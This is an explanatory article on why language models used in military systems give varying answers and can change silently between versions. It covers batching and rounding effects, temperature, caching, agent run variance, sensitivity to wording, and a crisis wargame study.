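# Nondeterminism and silent version changes in language models used in military systems

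## Language models in military use and the rule of fielding what was tested

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a document and an instruction, it generates an answer piece by piece, which makes it useful for summarizing, translating, drafting and sorting. Armed forces now use language models for office work, reading intelligence and planning strikes. They also have an old rule that equipment should be fielded as tested and not altered without a review. Language models fit this rule badly because the same model can answer the same question in different ways, and the model a unit uses today may differ from the one it tested.

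Suppose a headquarters buys a tool that marks incoming reports as urgent or routine. Before accepting it, the staff test it on 500 old reports that experienced officers have already sorted. Its labels match the officers' on 470 of them, or 94 percent, and the staff put it to work. Over the next months they learn that it underrates the terse messages of one liaison team, so a clerk reads those by hand. Then the supplier replaces the model inside the tool with a newer one. Nobody on the staff notices, because the screen and the product name stay the same. If they repeated the test, the new model would match the officers on 480 reports, a net gain of ten. It would correct 25 of the 30 earlier errors but make 15 new ones, so 40 of the 500 reports would be marked differently. The clerk is still checking the liaison team's messages, while the new errors occur in other reports.

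The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a known concern. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described it in March 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) was about to replace one model with others. Operators learn by trial and error which outputs to double-check. Even when they know a swap is coming, as they did here, they keep looking for the old model's mistakes afterward, while the new one makes different ones.

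Tools of roughly this kind exist. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said in November 2026 that his team had built a "Spot Report Agent" for the White House's World Cup task force. It cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The article doesn't give an error rate.

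### Weights, serving stack and the place where a model runs

A language model processes text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Strictly speaking, a version of a model is one set of weights stored in files.

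Weights do nothing by themselves. Everything else that shapes the output is called the serving stack. It includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator usually places before the user's text and that the user may never see. In the sorting tool, the system prompt might define what counts as urgent. The stack also includes the chips, the numerical code that runs on them, the way the software batches requests from several users, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, the filters that block or rewrite text, and sometimes a router that sends a request to one of several models. A change to any part of the stack can change what the user reads, even if the weights stay the same.

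Several companies may own different parts of a system. The White House budget office allowed for this in a December 2025 memo on buying language models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, a vendor that resells another firm's model may have to disclose what it has added, such as "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters." Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, while the other items belong to the serving stack. The memo encourages agencies to apply these terms to national security systems but does not require it. Pentagon guidance from October 2026, which applies the memo to defense contracts, acknowledges that what a contractor can disclose will depend on its relationship with the model's developer.

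Who can change a model depends on where its weights are stored. A vendor or cloud provider that runs the model on its own machines can install new weights or software at any time, and customers get the change at once unless they have arranged otherwise. A copy on a closed network, cut off from the internet, stays the same until somebody installs another. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," Scientific American was told by a source close to Palantir, the data-analytics company that hosted the US firm Anthropic's model Claude inside secure military networks. A closed network therefore keeps the vendor from changing the model remotely, but the unit that depends on the model may still have no say over the contractor or office that installs new versions.

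### Where armed forces use language models

Most of the public record is American. The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers how securely a system stores and processes data, not whether a model sorts reports correctly.

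The reported number of users has grown fast, though officials do not always count the same thing. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, cited 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million people "using AI every day" six months later (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that just over 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once in its first six months. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone who tried the portal came back daily, which is hard to believe. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reported more than 1.7 million unique users between launch and the end of August. In late September, the Pentagon's top AI officer claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in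 one week* (Graham, 2026). Either some 300,000 people joined within weeks of the new models' arrival, or the counts are based on different definitions. By any of these counts, a change to one of the portal's models could affect a very large number of people at once.

The models are intended for ordinary staff work. MeriTalk lists planning, policy, logistics and administration for ChatGPT, and market research and supply chains for Grok. It is less clear how much users can automate. The CDAO counts hundreds of thousands of AI agents, meaning programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Yet *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who uses the portal and who said in September that it had no API, the interface through which other software calls a model directly, and that he could not build agents there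 at all. Perhaps the two statements use "agent" in different senses. Either way, without an API, a staff using the sorting tool cannot have a script rerun its 500 test reports every night to catch an update, so somebody has to paste them in.

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools that assign security classifications to documents, with a first limited version due within 180 days. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* does not specify whether the tools use a language model. If the pilot meets its goals, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, so assigning the same document two different classifications would be a serious fault.

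In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks. In July 2025, the CDAO announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it was already offering AI models inside several of the department's data platforms (CDAO, 2025). Still, Anthropic's Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on classified networks until early 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on those networks.

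The best-known system there is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control platform, which began in 2017 as an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. It now draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and lets users find targets, weigh responses and follow the results on one screen. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to officials cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The language model is only one component of Maven. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in pictures, and a separate recommender proposes a weapon for each. The language model was Claude when the war with Iran began in February 2026. By September, Claude was being removed from the Pentagon's networks, and Michael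 was describing how Maven's users compared ChatGPT and Grok.

Maven has spread beyond the United States. NATO acquired a version in March 2025, but Tom's Hardware does not mention a language model in it, so the purchase is little evidence that NATO uses one.

In March 2026, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave Scientific American the most specific public description of how closely the language model was connected to weapons. She said the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than like an agent that acts on its own. According to her, Claude sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places, and had no connection to "effectors", so it could not send a command to a weapon.

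Press reports from the same weeks suggest that Claude was more closely involved in the strikes than the word "chatbot" implies. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together produced hundreds of possible targets before the war, with coordinates and a ranking by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing the Guardian, that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and applies automated reasoning to the legal grounds for a strike. These accounts are second-hand, and the Post's relies on a few unnamed people. They also describe the combined system, so it is unclear how much of the ranking came from Claude and how much from Maven's other software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what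 role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*.

None of this contradicts Kahn on the narrow point, and none of the later reports describes a language model that fires a weapon. OpenAI, whose model now runs in Maven, says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or to make "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not cover Grok.

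But a decision aid can matter a great deal without any link to a weapon. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. At that pace, few people will redo a ranking by hand. If an update moves a target from fortieth place to fourth, whoever reads the list from the top will reach that target sooner.

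### Configuration control

Engineers' standard defense against unnoticed changes is configuration control. They list an item's components and their versions, and an authority approves that list as the baseline for judging later changes. Nothing in the baseline may change until reviewers have decided whether to allow the change and which tests to repeat. A running record shows which version each unit holds, and auditors compare the equipment in the field with that record.

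The headquarters with the sorting tool could follow all of these steps and still miss the update. If its baseline lists only the product name, the new model matches the baseline. Nobody on the staff made a change, so nobody submits one for review. The record still appears correct, and the auditor finds the expected name. The error is in the first step, where the staff identified the component by a name that the supplier could give to a different model.

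Nobody tests every copy of a system in every situation, so a certificate rests on two premises, that one item passed the tests and that the item in the field is the same. For ordinary software, the second premise is easy to check. A short calculation produces a fingerprint of each file, and if the fingerprints of the tested and fielded files match, the files are for practical purposes identical. A unit that holds a model's weights on its own machines can check them this way, although it must also account for the serving stack. A unit that reaches the model over a network never has the files, so it must rely on the host's assurance that the model is the same.

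The first premise is also weaker for language models. When a conventional program handles a test case correctly, engineers can usually expect it to give the same result again under the same conditions. A language model's score of 470 out of 500 describes one run, on one phrasing of each report.

The tool in use can thus differ from the tool that was tested in three ways. Randomness can make an unchanged model mark the same report urgent in one run and routine in the next. Differences in wording can make the model sort two reports with the same meaning into different categories. A version change after testing can replace the model's weights or serving stack while the interface stays the same.

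## Why the same model gives different answers to the same input

Engineers call a component nondeterministic if the same input can produce different outputs. In a language model, this comes partly from deliberate random sampling and partly from rounding in the arithmetic. Operators can often turn off the sampling, but the rounding is harder to control because its effect depends on the machine and what else the machine is running.

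### From scores to text

The probability of each possible next token comes from a score that the model computes first. Suppose an analyst asks for a one-word label for a vessel, and only two tokens have a realistic chance: "hostile", with a score of 2.0, and "unknown", with 1.9. The softmax formula turns such scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The sum runs over all candidate tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.9) is 6.69, so "hostile" has a probability of 7.39 / 14.08, or 52.5 percent. At T = 0.2, dividing by T widens the gap between the two scores from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the probability of "hostile" to 62.2 percent.

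Software then draws a token with these probabilities. If the analyst submits the same report twice at T = 1, the two labels disagree about half the time. At T = 0.2 they still disagree 47 percent of the time. In a clearer case, where "hostile" scores 5.0 and "unknown" still scores 1.9, the software draws "unknown" 4.3 percent of the time at T = 1 and about once in five million draws at T = 0.2. A low temperature makes the label nearly certain in clear cases but only slightly reduces disagreement in close ones, where an analyst is most likely to want help.

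At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the label is then "hostile" every time. An operator can also keep the draw and make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random-looking numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the draw, not any variation in the arithmetic.

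A single token can change the rest of a text because the model's scores for all later tokens depend on it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state. If the model's reasoning includes "the current year is 2021", the answer will differ from the one that follows "2024". The paper presents the hypothesis that a few "forking tokens" change the outcome, while most tokens affect only the surface of a text.

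The vessel's label could easily be such a token. After "hostile", the most likely continuation is a list of reasons for concern, while after "unknown" it may be a request for better identification. Either paragraph would read as a considered judgment, and the analyst couldn't tell from it that the two labels had been almost equally likely.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

If a model does not pick words at random, the same input should give the same text. The output of commercial services still varies, partly because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format stores it as 1250.

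A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. An ordinary computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from so large a sum, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. In another demonstration, the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

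A model computes its scores from very long sums, so tiny differences of this kind are unavoidable if the order of addition changes. Many engineers assumed the order changes because a chip's cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. When it multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical to the last bit. It argues that the steps that generate text typically contain no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first.

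The company traces the problem to batching, in which a server saves time by processing several users' requests together. When there are many requests, each core can add up one request's sum from beginning to end. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the numerical code splits a single sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how the result is rounded. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. Replaying every request on the server in the same batches would reproduce the outputs, but an individual user supplies only one of those requests.

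Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The first difference was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. It also accounts for very little of the variation among the answers. The 992 answers that agreed at that point must have split many more times later, or the most common full text would have appeared far more than 78 times. The company didn't assess whether any of the 80 versions contained an error, and it reports only one prompt.

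The company then replaced the numerical code with a batch-invariant version, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of how many other requests share the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is the strongest evidence for the company's account, because changing only the suspected cause removed the whole effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source serving program, has since gained a deterministic mode based on the same work. Such modes slow a server down, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this is why engineers use them mostly for debugging and verification.

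### Chips, number formats and long answers

Batch size is one of several conditions that affect the rounding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The weights and the questions stayed the same. Two of the models were reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

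The following table gives Yuan and colleagues' standard deviations across the 12 set-ups when the chips calculated in BF16, a common format that uses 16 bits for each number. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition math problems, and MATH500 is a set of 500.

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Answer length, AIME'24 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
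| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

The 9.15-point difference amounts to only about three AIME problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Answer length shows the effect more clearly, since a reasoning model's answer to the same problem could change by thousands of tokens because of different chips or a different batch size.

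The answers usually diverged where two candidates for the next word had nearly equal probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up. On another, "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64, and the answers differed from that word on. Using FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits and so rounds much more finely, nearly eliminated the spread in accuracy on AIME'24 for all four models. On MATH500, it reduced the share of problems on which the first model's answers diverged from over 90 percent to 2.2 percent.

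Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete and quotes a sentence from their paper as an example of it. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit either account, since their 12 set-ups differ in the conditions that make numerical code divide a sum differently. They tested no model with more than 8 billion weights and warn that models above 70 billion may behave differently. The Feynman experiment used a model with 235 billion weights, so size alone evidently doesn't remove the problem.

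Batch-invariant code removes variation on one kind of chip, but its results still depend on the chip's architecture, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). This matters to a military buyer because a vendor might test a model in its own data center and then install the same files on older chips in a closed network. A fingerprint check would confirm that the weights match, but even at temperature zero the two installations could label the same vessel differently.

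Numerical variation is likely to change the model's choice of token only where the leading candidates have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of chip, including a Huawei one, and found that the variation barely affects probabilities near 0 or 1 and has the most effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. It also found that the variation can change the text when the temperature is above zero. Fixing the seed may therefore also fail to make the output repeatable, because the same random number can select a different token once the probabilities have changed.

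### Agents that take many steps

An agent repeats the process many times. The model generates an instruction for a tool, such as a search or a file edit, then software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model uses to generate its next instruction. If two runs differ at an early step, the model is soon using different text in each run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on 500 real programming problems. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They ran each combination on all the problems ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with identical settings. Setting the temperature to zero didn't narrow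 the spread. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

Most of the instability is not visible in the overall score. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. An officer who sees such an agent complete a task in a demonstration learns that it can do the task, but learns little about whether it will do so again.

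Medicine is perhaps closer to staff work than programming is, since a medical agent also turns a case file into orders. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reran two models on the same 50 clinical tasks at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. Both models' repeated runs ended in different sets of orders more often at the higher temperature. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, runs typically diverged at the first step, but the clinical content of the orders diverged in only one of the four.

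*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analyzed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to each tool. Variation in those details had no significant link to success, whereas changes in the choice or order of tools did. Many differences between runs may therefore be harmless, such as entering "Queens" in one and "New York City" in another. This finding may not apply to tools that need exact details. An agent can word a database search in several ways, but it must give a mapping tool the correct grid reference.

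### Randomness that vendors keep on purpose

Rounding differences are a by-product of fast arithmetic, and an operator with enough control over the serving stack can remove them. Vendors keep the random draw because it often improves the answers. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4 percent of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at zero. That is a large drop to accept for repeatability, especially as the runs at zero still differed from each other. Another agent scored about the same at both temperatures (63.5 and 63.8 percent), so the benefit depends on the model.

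For a similar reason, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. Google has optimized the model's reasoning for that value, and lower settings may lead to "looping or degraded performance", particularly on hard mathematical or reasoning tasks.

Variation also makes retries useful, because repeating a failed answer would not solve the problem. The agent that solved 34.4 percent of its problems on one attempt solved 52.9 percent within five because its attempts differed. A user benefits only if something can pick out the good attempt, as automated tests do for computer code, and there is no such test for whether a vessel is hostile. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for variability on principle, but it also cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

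Some vendors have withdrawn the temperature setting from some models. Google ignores any temperature customers send to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it says that later models will reject such requests with an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page gives the same rule for business customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, 2026.

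For configuration control, an error is better than a silently ignored setting. Suppose an integrator has recorded "temperature 0" in the approved baseline. If the new model rejects the setting, the software stops working and somebody investigates. If the service ignores it, the software runs and the configuration file still contains a zero, but the answers are drawn at random. Google advises customers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system prompt. A rule such as "label a vessel unknown unless two sensors agree" may well widen the gap between the two scores, but the answer is still drawn at random.

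Several recent models also generate reasoning before every answer, and customers cannot turn this off. Anthropic made it compulsory on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The answer lengths in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge, so reasoning may make answers harder to repeat even as it improves them.

These rules apply to the vendors' commercial services, and the versions on GenAI.mil may differ. If the portal still has no API, its users probably cannot set a temperature. A unit that runs a model with public weights on its own machines controls the temperature itself, but is also responsible for the rest of the serving stack.

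### A dedicated server with little load

If other people's requests cause the variation at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab explains, a military server with few users should be nearly free of it. A staff could send one request at a time so that each batch contained only one. This would suit closed networks, where the public cannot add to the load.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested open-weight models on rented machines, sending requests one at a time at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The workload was 80 tasks in which an agent uses tools over several exchanges, with about ten requests per task. The researchers ran it twice on each of ten combinations of model, number format and serving program.

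When the researchers switched off prefix caching, every task produced the same output in both runs, across all 277,280 tokens. With it on, between 8.8 and 77.5 percent of the tasks took a different course when repeated. Prefix caching, which most serving programs turn on by default, stores intermediate results for text that the server has already processed and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text. This avoids a lot of repeated computation for agents, which send their whole growing transcript at every step.

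The likely reason is again the order of addition. A server that reuses stored results processes fewer new tokens at once than one that starts from the beginning, so the numerical code groups its sums differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* presents this as an interpretation, since the researchers did not trace the individual calculations. Firmer evidence comes from restoring the stored results to the same state, after which the outputs always repeated exactly. In one configuration, most of the variation came from a second store, which keeps whole conversations. With that store at its default setting, 31 of 80 tasks changed on a rerun, and with it disabled, only one did.

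The quiet server was deterministic, but its input included everything in the cache as well as the request. Two watch officers who submit the same report at 0800 and at 1400 could get different answers because a colleague used the server in between. To reproduce an answer after an incident, investigators would need the contents of the cache at the time of the request, in addition to the request itself, the model version and the temperature. The server's response contains at most a count of the tokens it reused from the cache.

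Answers may vary more on smaller machines, because engineers often round a model's weights to fewer bits (quantization) to fit it on modest hardware. In one study, reusing stored results changed the course of 37.4 percent of tasks for a 7-billion-weight model with 16-bit weights, and 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights. The researchers traced most of the increase to the special arithmetic that their serving program uses for rounded weights, so another program might show a smaller effect. Their models had at most 14 billion weights and solved few of the agent tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular military system.

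A run on 500 school mathematics problems gives some idea of how much harm this does. With 4-bit weights, the text of the answer differed on 45.4 percent of the problems depending on whether the server reused stored results. The model got 453 problems right one way and 459 the other, a difference that chance could explain. As with the sorting tool, more individual answers changed than the totals show, with nine going from wrong to right and three from right to wrong.

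A dedicated server can therefore give repeatable answers, but light load alone doesn't ensure it. Whoever runs the server must be able to set the temperature to zero, keep the same chips and software, and either disable the caches or reset them before each request. They must also hold the batch size constant or install batch-invariant code. Without that code, answers are guaranteed to repeat only while requests arrive one at a time. Requests to a headquarters server are most likely to overlap during an operation, so acceptance tests on an idle machine would not reflect the conditions in which staff most need the model.

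## How changes of wording and context change the answer

Suppose the headquarters with the sorting tool sets the temperature to zero, disables the caches and installs batch-invariant code. The tool is now repeatable, meaning that identical reports always get the same label. But one patrol writes "2 trucks halted N of bridge, no mvmt", while another writes "Two trucks have stopped north of the bridge and are not moving." The model receives two different inputs, and the server's settings don't ensure that both get the same label. The tool would be predictable only if an officer who had seen its label for one report could count on the same label for another report with the same meaning.

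*When Stability Fails* (2026) describes outputs that were repeatable but hard to predict. Models selected important genes from a fixed table of results. Individual prompts gave highly stable lists from run to run, but changing the prompt changed the list. Two of the most similar prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so wording alone may not explain all of the difference between their lists.

Conventional weapons software limits this problem by restricting what it accepts. A fire-control program typically receives a target's position in a fixed-format message. The specification lists the fields, their order, their units and the permitted range of each value, and the program rejects anything else. Engineers can test values at and just outside both ends of a range, then inspect the code to check that it treats the values in between the same way.

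No specification lists every way to report two halted trucks. If a report contains ten phrases and each has three equivalent versions, there are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to write it, not counting misspellings. Engineers also can't confirm that a model treats all these wordings the same by inspecting its weights.

### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by varying capitals, spacing, separators and the numbering of options, such as "(A)" or "[A]". For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the accuracy gap between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, a commercial model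 of the time, had a median gap of 6.4 points.

The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. A staff therefore can't assume that a good format will still be good after the model changes. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) found the same with newer models on electricity grid calculations. One change in prompt format increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73 percent and reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13 percent.

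Some of the sensitivity to wording in older studies came from poor scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid scoring programs often marked correct answers wrong because they came in an unexpected form. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates under rigid scoring. The deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged the meaning of the answers.

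Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are less sensitive to changes of wording than researchers had believed. Yet when people checked a sample of the answers, only 73 percent of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates. The other 27 percent were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as with the sorting tool's update.

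The best evidence that the effect has shrunk comes from the Law School Admission Test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions under three sets of instructions: a bare request, a detailed method for an "expert" to follow, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent under all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. With scores this high, few answers could have switched between right and wrong when the instructions changed. If GPT-5 missed 1.2 percent of the questions under one set of instructions and 1.4 percent under another, at most 2.6 percent of its answers could have switched.

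Ku changed the instructions but left the questions cleanly written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) damaged or reworded the questions, and checked samples to confirm that the changes removed nothing needed for an answer. The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

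| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, dropped words, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray formatting lowers the two commercial models' scores far less than the small open model's, but typos and missing words lower GPT-5's score about as much as the small model's. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the comparison may be unfair to it. However, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under word-level damage from 2.8 points to 2.4. The researchers ran each condition only once, so randomness may account for part of these figures.

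All these tests use questions with a correct answer, but staff also want advice on questions where the evidence may support more than one course. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and legal claims, and described the same odds in two ways, for instance as a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain at temperature zero. Overall, the recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4 percent for GPT-5.

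Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6 percent. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" (advice against acting) when it gave the chance of failure. A commander might not notice this shift, since both answers sound prudent, but may end the discussion after a "no" instead of ordering more reconnaissance. Zhang and colleagues also tried converting the probabilities to one standard form. In a smaller test with repeated runs, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2 to 6.7 percent.

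### Inconsistent advice in a military crisis

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) ran the most direct military test, reported in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, and asked what course of action to recommend to the American president. Models in earlier wargame studies had picked actions from a list, but these models answered in free text, as a staff officer would. The researchers therefore needed a way to measure how much two answers differed in meaning.

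The researchers compared answers using BERTScore, an established measure of text similarity. A smaller language model converts each token in both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and combines the results into a score B, which is close to 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The inconsistency of a set of answers is the average of 1 − B over every pair. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model, and each simulation produced 20 answers, which form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

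To learn what the scores mean, they altered texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the style gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ at least partly in meaning.

All five models showed inconsistency well above the level expected from rephrasing alone when they answered the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. One pair of GPT-4 answers had an inconsistency of 0.73. In both, GPT-4 called for diplomacy through the United Nations. But in one it withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs and held back further troops, while in the other it spent $200 million to speed up automated defenses for the naval force and allowed crews to use flares and sound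 cannons against Chinese maritime militia.

The models varied less when they had to respond to a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options. Replacing the countries' names with colors made little difference for most models.

To separate the effect of wording from chance, the researchers set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. For each bullet point, they chose at random among the original and two rewordings. They tested only the four OpenAI models, because Anthropic didn't promise identical outputs at temperature zero. In three of the models, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as random sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and in GPT-4 it caused less. Rewording caused significantly less inconsistency than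 sampling at a temperature of 1, but the answers still differed more than texts with the same meaning normally would.

The paper's abstract states that equivalent wordings can cause more inconsistency than temperature for most of the models, but the detailed results support this only for prompts that also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised. For three of the four models, those prompts produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. That variation isn't necessarily a fault, since a different crisis may call for different advice. The inconsistency measured for rewording alone may also be slightly too high, because commercial services vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

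Even with random sampling turned off, the advice in this wargame depended on the wording of the bullet points. The study covers one scenario, and newer models have replaced all five it tested.

### Newer models in nuclear scenarios

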